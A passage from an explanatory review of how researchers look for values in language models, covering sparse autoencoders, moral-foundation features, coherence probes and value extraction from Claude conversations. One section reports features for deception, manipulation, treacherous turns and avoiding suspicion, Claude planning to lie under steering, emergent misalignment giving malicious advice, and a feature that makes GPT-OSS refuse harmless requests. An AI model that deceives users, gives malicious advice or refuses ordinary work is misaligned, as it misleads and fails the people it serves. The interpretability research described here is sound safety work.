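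These results suggest that clustering may be poorly suited to finding values. Lampinen and colleagues found that whatever a network learns first tends to take up more variance, and that training on the hard property first narrowed the gap between it and the easy one. A language model learns topic, grammar and register early. An aversion to cruelty acquired in post-training would come late, and might take up little variance even if it determined how the model answers many requests. This is an extrapolation from small networks, but it is a reason not to treat the largest clusters as the model's priorities. In the worked example, register has the most variance, but that doesn't show that the model values formal writing.

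### A dictionary of directions

K-means also puts each text in exactly one group, although a text can involve several moral concerns. A sparse autoencoder can represent all of them at once, because it treats the activation as a sum of learned features.

It relies on the superposition hypothesis, which can be written as

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Each v is the direction for one concept, each a is the amount of that concept in the text, and m is much larger than the number of dimensions. A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 directions exactly at right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. These are good enough if most of the amounts are zero. For example, a text about school exams contains no concept of plumbing, so it does little harm if the exam and plumbing directions overlap slightly.

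The autoencoder tries to recover the directions and the amounts from the activations alone. Its first half, the encoder, computes the activity of each feature:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Because of the ReLU, a feature is either active to some degree or absent. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its activity and adds up the results, along with a constant c:

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

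Training adjusts all of these weights to reduce the average of

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₘ‖dₘ‖)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activation, and the second is a penalty for using features, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Templeton and colleagues include the length of each direction in the penalty because the autoencoder could otherwise lower it without using fewer features, by making the activities tiny and the directions long. Dividing each direction by its length gives the unit arrow that researchers use for steering.

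A dictionary with three entries is enough to show the arithmetic. All the constants are 0.

| Entry | Direction d | Encoder weights w |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) |
| Exams | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) |
| Cooking | (−0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, −0.6) |

Suppose a student's complaint about a rigged exam gives the activation (5, 4). The encoder computes 1.25 × 4 = 5 for fairness and 5 − 0.75 × 4 = 2 for exams. For cooking it gets −6.4, which ReLU turns into 0. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the two active entries:

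5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (1, 0) = (3, 4) + (2, 0) = (5, 4)

The error is 0 and the penalty is 7λ, but lower activities give a smaller sum of the two. If λ is 1, lowering the activities to about 4.7 and 1.7 adds 0.31 to the error and takes 0.63 off the penalty. Templeton and colleagues call this effect shrinkage and think it significantly harms their results. As λ rises, exams is the first entry whose activity reaches 0, and when λ is above 6.4, the reconstruction with the smallest sum uses only fairness.

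The penalty therefore removes weak components first, and the error term also favours strong ones. Lampinen and colleagues note that an autoencoder that minimises squared error will favour whatever has the most variance, so it may neglect something that matters to the model's output. A dictionary reduces this problem, because a weak feature can have its own entry alongside a strong one, but doesn't eliminate it. The three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations, so up to 35% may have been left unexplained.

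### Working out what a feature means

Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, researchers run the model on a large collection of text, find the passages where the feature is most active, and look for what they have in common. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the usual shortcut of giving the passages to another language model and asking it for a label. When they mapped 16,384 labelled features from one of Google's Gemma models, many were about programming, probably because the training data contained a lot of code.

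A label based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly may not fit the weaker ones. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 passages matched the label for each of four features. Passages that strongly activated a feature nearly always matched its label, but those that weakly activated it matched less well. A feature for bridges, tunnels and railways was also slightly active on mechanics' instructions about threading something through a hole. Checking whether a feature becomes active every time its concept appears was harder, so a feature labelled "deception" may miss many deceptions. A readable label also doesn't prove that a dictionary is good. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues found that dictionaries with partly random components scored almost as well for interpretability as fully trained ones.

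No one can read millions of features, so researchers have to search them. Templeton and colleagues mostly wrote prompts about a concept that interested them and looked at which features were active, often excluding any that were also active on contrasting prompts. A search like this begins with a human category, just as a probe does, but the dictionary supplies a ready-made set of directions. When the researchers used the same few examples to build directions by subtraction, they couldn't interpret any of them, and most failed to steer the model as expected. A probe built from a handful of examples draws on very little data, while a dictionary has already been trained on a huge amount of text.

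### Features for deceit, flattery and power

In 2024, researchers searching Claude 3 Sonnet found features for secrecy, manipulation, flattery, hiding one's strength and "treacherous turns", in which someone gains trust and then betrays it. The passages that activated the treacherous-turn feature were about companies that add advertisements once they dominate a market and prosecutors who break their word after a confession. When the researchers held the secrecy feature at five times its highest observed activity, Claude planned in its private notes to lie to the user. Turning up a feature for openness and honesty made Claude answer accurately on a prompt where it otherwise falsely claims to have forgotten a word.

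Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into these features. Knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different, and a model that has read many stories of betrayal will have some way of representing betrayal. In another experiment, the researchers set a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation. Claude alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for the abuse, so even this strong an intervention didn't suppress whatever produced the objections.

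More recent studies have narrowed the search by comparing two models, or one model before and after some training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong answers in a single area, such as car maintenance, and it began to give malicious advice on all kinds of topics. When asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. The researchers ranked a dictionary of 2.1 million features by how much more active each had become after this training. They then steered the model with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour.

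The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the retrained models suppressed them. Several other features were about sarcasm, including one for long passages of satirical bad advice. When the training data mixed good and bad examples, the toxic persona became more active with only 5% bad examples, although the standard test still found no malicious answers at that level.

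A search based on moral foundations would probably have described the retrained model as caring less about harm and fairness. The dictionary suggests instead that the model had begun to play a type of character, which explains why training it on bad advice about cars led it to suggest bank robbery. Nobody had labelled any text as "toxic persona" or "sarcastic advice". The researchers did use a test for the behaviour they were trying to explain when they chose the final ten features. But when they ranked the features using only the training examples, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100.

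*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared models from different developers. A crosscoder is a dictionary of features that rebuilds the activations of two models at once, and this one reserved some features for each model alone. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, one such feature corresponded to agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. The model normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Turning the feature up made it write propaganda, and turning it down made it answer more truthfully. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a feature for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority. Each feature had a strong effect on its own model and almost none on the other.

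Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find political features, based on earlier work, but they didn't expect a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Turning this feature up made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they turned it down, the model tried to reproduce protected texts instead of refusing, though it mostly made them up. Most of the features that belonged to only one model weren't related to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers recommend the method for producing leads that other tests can check.

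The results from turning features down are more informative about values than those from most steering experiments, because these models produce the Tiananmen and copyright refusals without intervention, and suppressing the features weakened them. This is close to the removal test for whether information inside a model drives its choices. The results don't show how general the disposition is. A model that refuses to reproduce song lyrics may be following a narrow rule about copyright, without any wider concern for songwriters.

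Developers now use dictionaries to examine their own new models. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview analysed the internal causes of the model's overly aggressive actions and discussed a set of "transgressive action" features. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of that work, lists others for strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion, and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The guilt feature might only activate at points in a story where a person would feel guilty, which would not show that the model has a conscience.

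## How can unsupervised discovery return its own assumptions?

An unsupervised method needs a rule for what counts as a concept, such as closeness in k-means or sparsity in a sparse autoencoder, even though it doesn't need a list of moral categories. Researchers also choose the training text, decide which results to examine, and name them. Any of these choices can determine part of what they find.

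### Why the data don't determine the concepts

Suppose each activation has two numbers, x for how much a text is about care and y for how much it is about fairness. Across a large collection of texts, the two numbers vary independently, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On graph paper the texts form a round cloud. Its density at any point is proportional to

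exp(−(x² + y²) / 2)

which depends only on the distance from the centre, so turning the paper leaves the cloud unchanged.

We can therefore describe the same texts with two other numbers:

u = (x + y) / √2 and v = (x − y) / √2

Here u measures moral concern in general, and v measures whether that concern is more about care than fairness. These numbers are also independent and follow the same bell curves, because u² + v² equals x² + y². The cloud alone gives an algorithm no basis for choosing care and fairness over u and v, or over any other pair of perpendicular axes.

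In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved more generally that methods for splitting data into separate underlying factors can't succeed without assumptions about both the model and the data. In their experiments, they also found no apparent way to tell, without labels, which trained models had separated the factors well.

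A sparse autoencoder avoids this problem by assuming that each text involves only a few concepts. A text purely about care is at (3, 0) on the original axes, where its coordinates total 3, and at (2.12, 2.12) on the new axes, where they total 4.24. The autoencoder's penalty for using features would therefore favour the original axes. But if care and fairness usually occur together, a typical text is at (3, 3) on the original axes, where the total is 6, and at (4.24, 0) on the new axes, where it is 4.24. The same penalty would then favour a single feature for both concerns. Whether the dictionary has a separate entry for fairness can thus depend on how often the training text mentions fairness without care.

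### What each kind of dictionary can find

Sparse autoencoders also differ in the rule that determines which features are active. Under ReLU, a feature is active when its score, w · h + b, is above 0. JumpReLU replaces 0 with a threshold that the autoencoder learns for each feature. TopK keeps the k highest-scoring features, where the researcher chooses k, and turns off the rest.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each rule limits which concepts a dictionary can find. A feature's receptive field is the set of activations for which the feature is active. For a feature to stand for exactly one concept, its receptive field has to match the region where that concept's activations lie. Each rule allows only certain shapes of receptive field, so choosing a rule amounts to assuming that concepts have those shapes.

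Aristotle described courage as a mean between cowardice and recklessness. A model might represent this with cowardly acts at 0, brave acts at 5 and reckless acts at 10 along one direction. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it could cover courage and recklessness, or courage and cowardice, but never courage alone. JumpReLU has the same limitation, because changing the threshold only moves the boundary. Under TopK, a courage feature could score highest in the middle and below other features at both ends, provided that the three kinds of act lie at different angles from the origin.

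The ReLU dictionary could still record courage as a combination, with one feature active and another inactive. But researchers usually name features one at a time, from the passages that activate them most. The top passages for a feature that covers both courage and recklessness would all be about reckless acts, so researchers would not learn that the model represented courage.

The other assumption is about how many directions a concept needs. Earlier work suggests that truth may need only one, while the days of the week need two because they form a loop in a plane. TopK activates the same number of features for every input, so it can't use more of them for a concept that needs more directions. Hindupur and colleagues summarise the three rules as follows.

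| Rule | Where a feature can be active | Concepts without a flat boundary | Concepts with different numbers of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | One side of a flat boundary | No | Yes |
| JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | No | Yes |
| TopK | A set of pyramid-shaped regions | Yes, if they differ in angle | No |

In tests on artificial data and real activations, dictionaries missed concepts that did not fit their assumptions. SpaDE, a new kind of dictionary designed to allow for both properties, found some of the missing concepts. By the paper's own argument, SpaDE must also miss concepts that do not fit its assumptions.

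Differences between dictionaries can also look like differences between models. Yu and colleagues compared the features of the base Llama-3.1-8B with those of its post-trained version. The base model's features best matched the directions for fairness and loyalty, while the post-trained model's best matched those for care and sanctity. Yu and colleagues attribute the change to post-training, but the two dictionaries came from different teams, which used different versions of TopK and different training text. The text included chat data only for the post-trained model's dictionary. To test whether the change came from post-training or from the dictionaries, researchers could train the same kind of dictionary on the same text for both models.

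### Concepts that form curves

A sparse autoencoder represents every activation as a sum of straight directions, but some concepts seem to be curved. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted activations from Llama-3.1-8B for texts that differed only in a temperature, an age, a colour or a day of the week. The activations formed smooth curves and surfaces, with similar values next to each other. When they moved an activation from the centre of the Wednesday group to the centre of the Thursday group, the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the arrangement affects what the model writes.

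A dictionary can represent a curve with a small group of features that span the flat space containing it, or with many features that each cover a short stretch of it. Bhalla and colleagues found that real dictionaries mix the two. Some stretches have several redundant features, and the curve is rarely visible in any single feature. In a test with artificial curves, a dictionary of 512 features captured the curves best when about four features were active at a time, a number the researcher sets in advance.

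Schwartz treats his circle of values as a continuum, so a model might plausibly represent it as a curve. If it did, a small dictionary might divide the curve into ten stretches and a large one into forty. A researcher could then report ten or forty values, even though the number came from the size of the dictionary. This is speculative, because Han and colleagues recovered the circle only roughly, and from vectors they had built for Schwartz's own ten values.

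Bhalla and colleagues suggest looking for groups of features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This method recovered the artificial curves and found new ones in real activations, but the researchers consider it unreliable as long as single features respond to several things.

### Why rare concepts go missing

Nobody has a list of a real model's true concepts to compare with a dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations, each a sum of about 20 of 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. They set the dictionaries to the correct number of concepts and the correct number active at a time, an advantage that no study of a real model has.

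In the more realistic version of the test, the most common concept appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four kinds of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance, which would usually count as a good result. But three of them, including JumpReLU, recovered only 7% to 9% of the true concepts, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered concepts were common. The most common 8% of concepts accounted for about 55% of all appearances, so a dictionary could rebuild activations fairly well while missing most of the concepts.

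TopK did far better when every concept was equally common, recovering 99.9% of them, so a sparse autoencoder can find the right concepts under some conditions. But the other three kinds of autoencoder still recovered almost nothing, and concepts in real text are far from equally common. The artificial concepts also appeared independently of one another, which real ones don't. On real activations, TopK dictionaries with partly random components scored about as well as fully trained ones, so Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's success came from the simplified test.

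These results are a problem for anyone looking for values, because many values matter only in rare situations. Suppose a model strongly resists helping people track down a former partner who is hiding from them, and one text in 200,000 involves such a request. An equally strong concept that appears in one text in 20 contributes 10,000 times as much to the reconstruction error. A feature for the rare concept would therefore reduce the autoencoder's error very little, however firmly the model refuses. If the dictionary has no such feature, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks the value.

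A researcher could train the dictionary on text with many such requests, but to collect that text, they would have to suspect that the model cares about people in hiding. Unsupervised discovery was supposed to make that kind of guess unnecessary.

### The same data with a different seed

Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries that differed only in their seeds. For a part of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per dictionary, only 30% were shared across seeds. TopK dictionaries depended more on the seed than ReLU ones, although TopK was the most successful kind in the artificial test. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, but shouldn't be taken as a complete list of the features a model uses.

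Some features are more stable than others. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another dictionary. The stable features accounted for most of the dictionary's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones were mostly rare and responded to surface details of the text. Individual unstable features didn't reappear, but the regions of activation space they lay in did. Similarly, in the round cloud, two algorithms could find the same plane but draw different axes in it.

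Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a more optimistic account. They assume that every activation is a sparse sum of concepts from one fixed set. They prove that, under certain conditions, dictionaries of increasing size will recover more and more of that set, starting with the most common concepts. They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk from the window every day. With a tiny vocabulary, that person might invent the word "sidewalktree". But describing a tree on its own would then require a second word, "nosidewalk", so "tree" and "sidewalk" would be a better pair of words.

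The theory predicts that common features will survive changes in the dictionary's size and training text. The researchers tested this on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries had matches at all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 entries. Pairs of dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the axes of greatest variance, most pairs shared no features and none shared more than 15%.

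These results suggest that common features aren't arbitrary, at least in embedding models. They are less reassuring about rare features. The theory implies that a dictionary will recover rare concepts last, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that rare features are the least stable. A researcher who finds a rare feature for guilt or revenge should therefore check whether it reappears with another seed. If it doesn't, the model might still represent the concept, but the feature's boundaries came partly from chance.

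### How the moral foundations came back

For their bottom-up analysis, Yu and colleagues used ready-made dictionaries for four models, each with about 33,000 to 131,000 features. The dictionaries needed no labels, but the researchers searched them for moral features using directions they had already fitted to labelled scenes for the five moral foundations. At every fourth layer, they kept the ten features with the highest cosine similarity to each foundation's direction.

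This step excluded any moral concept that the theory leaves out, such as wasting other people's time, unless its feature happened to point in roughly the same direction as one of the foundations. The selected features matched the foundation directions better than we would expect for an arbitrary direction. But a direction taken from real text will probably match some features well whatever its subject, so a fairer comparison would use a direction for a non-moral contrast, such as cooking versus sport.

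To name the selected features, the researchers ran the models on 50,000 web documents and collected the passages that activated each feature most. They gave these passages to GPT-5.1 with definitions of the five foundations. They instructed it to write a neutral description first, then choose one of the foundations or "none", without forcing a moral reading. Five people who knew the theory then checked the features that GPT-5.1 had assigned to a foundation and corrected about 8% of them.

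Some of the assignments are convincing, such as care for a feature that was active on descriptions of atrocities, but others are unconvincing. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a feature for low-calorie, nutritious food counts as care. In the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, a feature for grading the quality of scientific studies counts as fairness, and one for assistants and their job titles, such as assistant professor, counts as authority. GPT-5.1's confidence score was 0.86 for all three. Someone who hadn't just read the definitions would probably have called them diet advice, research methods and job titles.

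The procedure didn't guarantee a feature for every foundation, since it produced no confident matches for loyalty. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the small sample of documents rather than to an absence of loyalty in the models. They may be right, but finding a foundation is only weak evidence for the theory if failing to find one doesn't count against it.

Researchers could learn more by leaving the definitions out of the prompt. They could also mix in features selected for a non-moral direction, without telling GPT-5.1 or the human reviewers which were which. If many of those features were also labelled as care or authority, the labels would be better evidence about the theory's flexibility than about the model.

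Yu and colleagues treat steering as their main evidence that the features are morally relevant. For each foundation, they added up the directions of its ten features, scaled the sum to length one and steered the model with it. They compared its effect on the moral questionnaire with that of the original foundation direction, which they call the dense vector. The summed features had the larger effect in 17 of the 20 comparisons, which covered five foundations in each of four models.

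This shows that a few features from a dictionary can shift a model's questionnaire answers at least as well as a direction fitted to labelled scenes, but not that the dictionary discovered the foundations independently. The researchers chose the ten features because they pointed the same way as the foundation's direction, so their sum should point roughly that way too. As in their other steering tests, they chose the best layer for each method and used a questionnaire based on the theory. They report no comparison with ten random features, or with ten selected for a non-moral direction.

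Some of the larger effects may also come from greater disruption. In the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the features at full strength lowered the score on a broad multiple-choice exam by about 3.4 points, compared with at most 0.6 for the dense vector. The features also clearly affected authority and loyalty in this model, while the dense vector barely did. Yu and colleagues suggest that post-training had "submerged" these concerns and that the features could still reach them. But steering that lowers exam scores may also change questionnaire answers for reasons unrelated to morality. In the other three models, exam scores fell by no more than 1.3 points, so disruption is a less likely explanation there.

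### What a readable name proves

A feature's name may reveal little about the model, even when the prompt used to generate the name contains no theory. Korznikov and colleagues measured how well a language model could describe the features in different dictionaries. GPT-4o-mini read up to 15 passages that strongly activated a feature and wrote a short description. A second copy then used the description to predict which of 100 passages activated the feature. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. Features from fully trained dictionaries scored 0.90 on average, and features from partly random ones scored 0.87.

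In one kind of partly random dictionary, every direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random starting direction. The dictionary had 73,728 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The researchers calculated that the chance of any of them coming close to a given direction was less than one in 10³¹⁵. So if the language model had a direction for kindness, these dictionaries would almost certainly have missed it. Yet one feature in the partly random dictionaries was described as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

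The description may have been accurate. When the researchers restricted a dictionary's directions, its encoder could still learn when to activate each feature, so a feature might respond to kind words even though its direction was nearly random. When they fixed the encoder at random values instead, about 30% of the features still scored above 0.7. This is probably because similar texts have similar activations, so the passages that score highest along a random direction often share a subject. We can therefore learn from a good description when a feature is active, but not whether the model itself uses the corresponding direction.

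These scores don't show that trained features are meaningless either. The tests may be too easy, like an exam on which students who skipped the course do nearly as well as those who attended. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the tests, not rejecting sparse autoencoders. On a different measure, fully trained dictionaries rebuilt activations significantly better than partly random ones in all 30 comparisons.

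They recommend training partly random dictionaries alongside any new one and reporting the difference. A study of values could also count the features labelled as kindness, deceit or guilt in each dictionary. If the partly random dictionaries had just as many, the labels would be poor evidence that the model is organised around those concepts.

### Coherence as a measure of success

Other unsupervised methods try to avoid naming altogether by looking for answers that fit together. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that represents truth. Researchers write each question in two versions, one answered "yes" and the other "no", and train a probe without telling it which answer is correct. If p⁺ is the probe's probability that the "yes" version is true and p⁻ is its probability for the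 "no" version, training reduces

L = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second rules out the trivial solution of always giving both answers a probability of 50%. The paper argues that truth satisfies these conditions and that few other features in a language model are likely to.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proved that arbitrary features can also satisfy the consistency conditions. For example, every question could ask whether an action is wrong, and some could mention a relative. A probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 whenever the question mentions a relative, and the reverse whenever it doesn't. The loss is then (1 + 0 − 1)² + 0² = 0 for every question, which is a perfect score, although the probe has learned only to detect relatives and nothing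 about right and wrong. Even a probe that did track wrongness would have the same loss if we reversed all its answers.

The proof shows that such a probe is possible, not that training will produce it. In experiments, Farquhar and colleagues found settings where unsupervised methods learned another prominent feature instead of knowledge. They expect future methods to have similar trouble, for example in distinguishing what a model knows from what a simulated character knows. The difficulty seems at least as great for values. A perfectly coherent set of moral answers could reflect the model's own leanings, the opinions of a typical internet user or those of a character in a story.

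In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) used an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization to have four language models label moral judgements without human supervision. On two collections of moral judgements, ETHICS and Norm Bank, the algorithm's labels beat those from all the base models and chatbots they compared it with. Models fine-tuned on these labels did at least as well as models fine-tuned on human labels. Among the moral frameworks tested, justice and commonsense morality had the largest relative gains.

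This is good evidence that base models contain a lot of information about human moral judgement, and that researchers can extract it without labels. But the benchmarks measure success by agreement with human labels. If a model had a coherent moral view that most people don't share, that view would count as a mistake. A high score can therefore show that a method has recovered familiar morality, but these tests can't identify values peculiar to a model.

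### Checking a discovery afterwards

Supporters of sparse autoencoders can accept much of this and still find them useful. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones, and argue that the best-known negative results all concern known concepts. In one study of 113 classification tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features did no better than ones built on ordinary activations. In another, asking a model to mention something worked better than steering it with a feature. In both studies the researchers already knew the concepts, so they had little need for a dictionary.

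A dictionary is more helpful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to ask about. Peng and colleagues describe a study in which a model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line, so it had apparently planned its rhyme. In another study, researchers used sparse autoencoders to analyse which kinds of answer people preferred in data for training assistants, and found that toxic answers often won and answers emphasising environmental sustainability tended to lose. These concepts are familiar, but a researcher might not have thought to test them.

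Peng and colleagues also point out that researchers can test a discovery without relying on the feature that suggested it. If a feature leads them to suspect that people mark down answers about sustainability, they can label the answers for that topic and check whether those answers lose more often. They can do this even if the feature missed half of the relevant answers or came from an unstable part of the dictionary.

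This is a good reply to the worries about naming, as long as the check doesn't reuse the theory that produced the name. Wang and colleagues' persona study came closer to meeting that condition than Yu and colleagues' work did, because it ranked features by how much their activity changed when GPT-4o began to misbehave, a criterion that didn't come from a theory of morality.

Checking afterwards can correct a misleading name, but it can't recover a concept missing from the dictionary. If the dictionary had no feature for the concern behind the model's refusal to help track down people in hiding, a researcher would have no feature to name or test.

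## Do models have value categories that human theories lack?

Researchers can also look for unfamiliar values in what models write. If a model regularly weighs a consideration that no psychologist has listed, that consideration should show up in its advice, whether or not a sparse autoencoder has a feature for it. Several projects have collected values from models' answers, and some report value systems that differ from Schwartz's. It is harder to tell whether the categories themselves are new, because each project relied on human words at some point.

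### 3,307 values from conversations with Claude

For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 conversations between people and Anthropic's Claude from one week of February 2025. They had a language model discard the conversations that were mainly about facts, such as whether a database query was correct, which left 308,210. They gave these to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked it to name the values the assistant expressed or demonstrated, in one to four words each. They defined a value as any normative consideration that seemed to influence an answer.

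Two public chatbot conversations illustrate the method. In one, a user demands proof that currency trading violates Islamic law, and the assistant explains that scholars disagree and recommends asking one. The extractor listed epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise. In the other, a user wants shorter titles for listings of plastic chillies and fake puddings, and the extractor listed helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. The second list shows that the extractor needs little evidence to count a value, since an assistant indifferent to efficiency would also have written short titles when asked. A stricter prompt that counted only values the assistant stated found none in that conversation.

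The main prompt produced 3,307 different values. To organise them, the researchers converted each value's label into numbers that represent its meaning, grouped similar labels with k-means and had a language model name the groups. They then grouped these groups in the same way and edited the names by hand. The resulting hierarchy has 266 small groups, 26 larger ones and five at the top.

| Top group | Share of all value mentions | What it covers |
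|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Quality, efficiency and use of resources |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Knowledge and sound reasoning |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships and community |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, security and preventing harm |
| Personal | 11.1% | Growth, authenticity and wellbeing |

The researchers had asked for five top groups and four levels, counting the original labels, so neither number is a finding. A formula then set the target size of the levels in between by multiplying the number of groups by the same factor at each step up. That factor is (5 / 3,307)^(1/3), or about 0.115, which would give roughly 380 and 44 groups. The real numbers are lower, perhaps because a later step merged duplicates.

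The most common values were helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness, each of which appeared in 14% to 23% of the conversations. Most of the others were rare and depended on the subject. To measure this, Huang and colleagues compared how often a value occurred in a type of task with how often it would occur there by chance:

r = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − p) × (1 − q))

In the formula r = (O − E) / √(E(1 − p)(1 − q)), O is the observed number of conversations with both the value and the task, E is the number expected by chance, and p and q are the overall shares of conversations with the value and with the task. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations are about relationships and Claude expresses "healthy boundaries" in 50. By chance, five conversations would be in both groups. If 30 are in both, r is 25 / √(5 × 0.95 × 0.9), or about 12. An r above 4.33 counted as significant.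 "Healthy boundaries" was associated with relationship advice, "human agency" with discussions of technology ethics, and "historical accuracy" with controversial events, where r was 24.55.

The values Claude expressed also depended on the user's. When Claude supported a user's values, it expressed the same values in 20.1% of cases, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted. Claude strongly resisted in only 3.0% of conversations, typically when someone wanted harmful or explicit content, and then tended to express values such as harm prevention. These cases are better evidence of a value than the thousands of helpful answers, because a wish to please the user can't explain them.

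Every value in Schwartz's theory seems to have an equivalent in the hierarchy, but few of the human frameworks the researchers examined include anything like "logical coherence" or "strategic thinking". Huang and colleagues suggest that AI systems may need value frameworks of their own. But Schwartz asked people what guides their lives, whereas the hierarchy describes Claude at work. The same extractor, run on emails from accountants or librarians, would probably find plenty of professionalism, clarity and accuracy. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the hierarchy describes something peculiar to Claude or something common to anyone whose job is answering questions.

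The method would also have trouble detecting a value that has no name. The extractor had to use short English phrases, so it would probably have labeled such a value with different approximate phrases in different conversations, scattering it across many labels. Human reviewers agreed with the extracted values in 98.8% of the 80 conversations they checked, but they were judging whether the English labels were reasonable. They also found some cases hard to interpret. For example, when Claude writes a prayer at a user's request, "religious devotion" describes the prayer but may not be one of Claude's values.

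### From word lists to factors

In 2024, Biedma and colleagues built ValueLex, an earlier attempt to derive a value system from models' own words. They asked models directly for words that represented their values, collected 745 words, and grouped those that tended to occur together into three main categories: competence, character and integrity.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, object that direct questions invite flattering or incomplete answers. They also doubt that words that occur together represent values that go together. As evidence, they note that the ValueLex words include nothing close to achievement, self-direction or hedonism, and that their co-occurrence mostly contradicts Schwartz's circle. This is an odd criticism of a search for values unlike ours, because a model with a different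 value system should contradict the circle.

Their own method starts from text that models wrote for other purposes, such as answers to requests for advice, along with the ValueLex words. One language model extracted short statements that reflected a value, and another named the values behind them. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 123 values. They then asked 33 models one question for each value, repeated the questions under 21 instructions, and had a language model score the answers. This gave them a table of scores with 693 rows, one for each combination of model and instruction, and 123 columns, one for each value.

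Factor analysis looks for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that explain why some columns of data rise and fall together. Ye and colleagues used a closely related method, principal component analysis. For example, we might score many models on four values and find that equity and empathy correlate at 0.8, boldness and adventure correlate at 0.6, and the two pairs are unrelated. The analysis then finds one main factor for each pair. A value's loading is its correlation with a factor, and for a pair with correlation r it equals √((1 + r) / 2).

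| Value | Loading on factor 1 | Loading on factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | 0.95 | 0 |
| Empathy | 0.95 | 0 |
| Boldness | 0 | 0.89 |
| Adventure | 0 | 0.89 |

Squaring a value's loading gives the share of its variation that the factor accounts for. That share is 90% each for equity and empathy and 80% each for boldness and adventure, so two numbers per model keep 85% of the variation in the original four values.

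Researchers have to name the factors themselves. A researcher who sees equity and empathy together in the first factor might call it "social responsibility", but "kindness" or "telling users what they like to hear" would fit the numbers equally well.

Factor analysis also depends on differences between models. If every model were equally averse to cruelty, the cruelty column would contain the same number in every row. It would correlate with nothing and drop out of the analysis, so this method can miss the values that all models hold most firmly.

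From the real table, Ye and colleagues obtained five factors.

| Factor | Some of the highest loadings |
|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity 0.89, empathy 0.89, teamwork 0.87 |
| Risk-taking | Challenge 0.81, boldness 0.80, stability −0.70 |
| Rule-following | Realism 0.71, order 0.69, responsibility 0.68 |
| Self-competence | Confidence 0.60, impact 0.53, proactivity 0.46 |
| Rationality | Objectivity 0.71, evidence-based 0.65, logic 0.62 |

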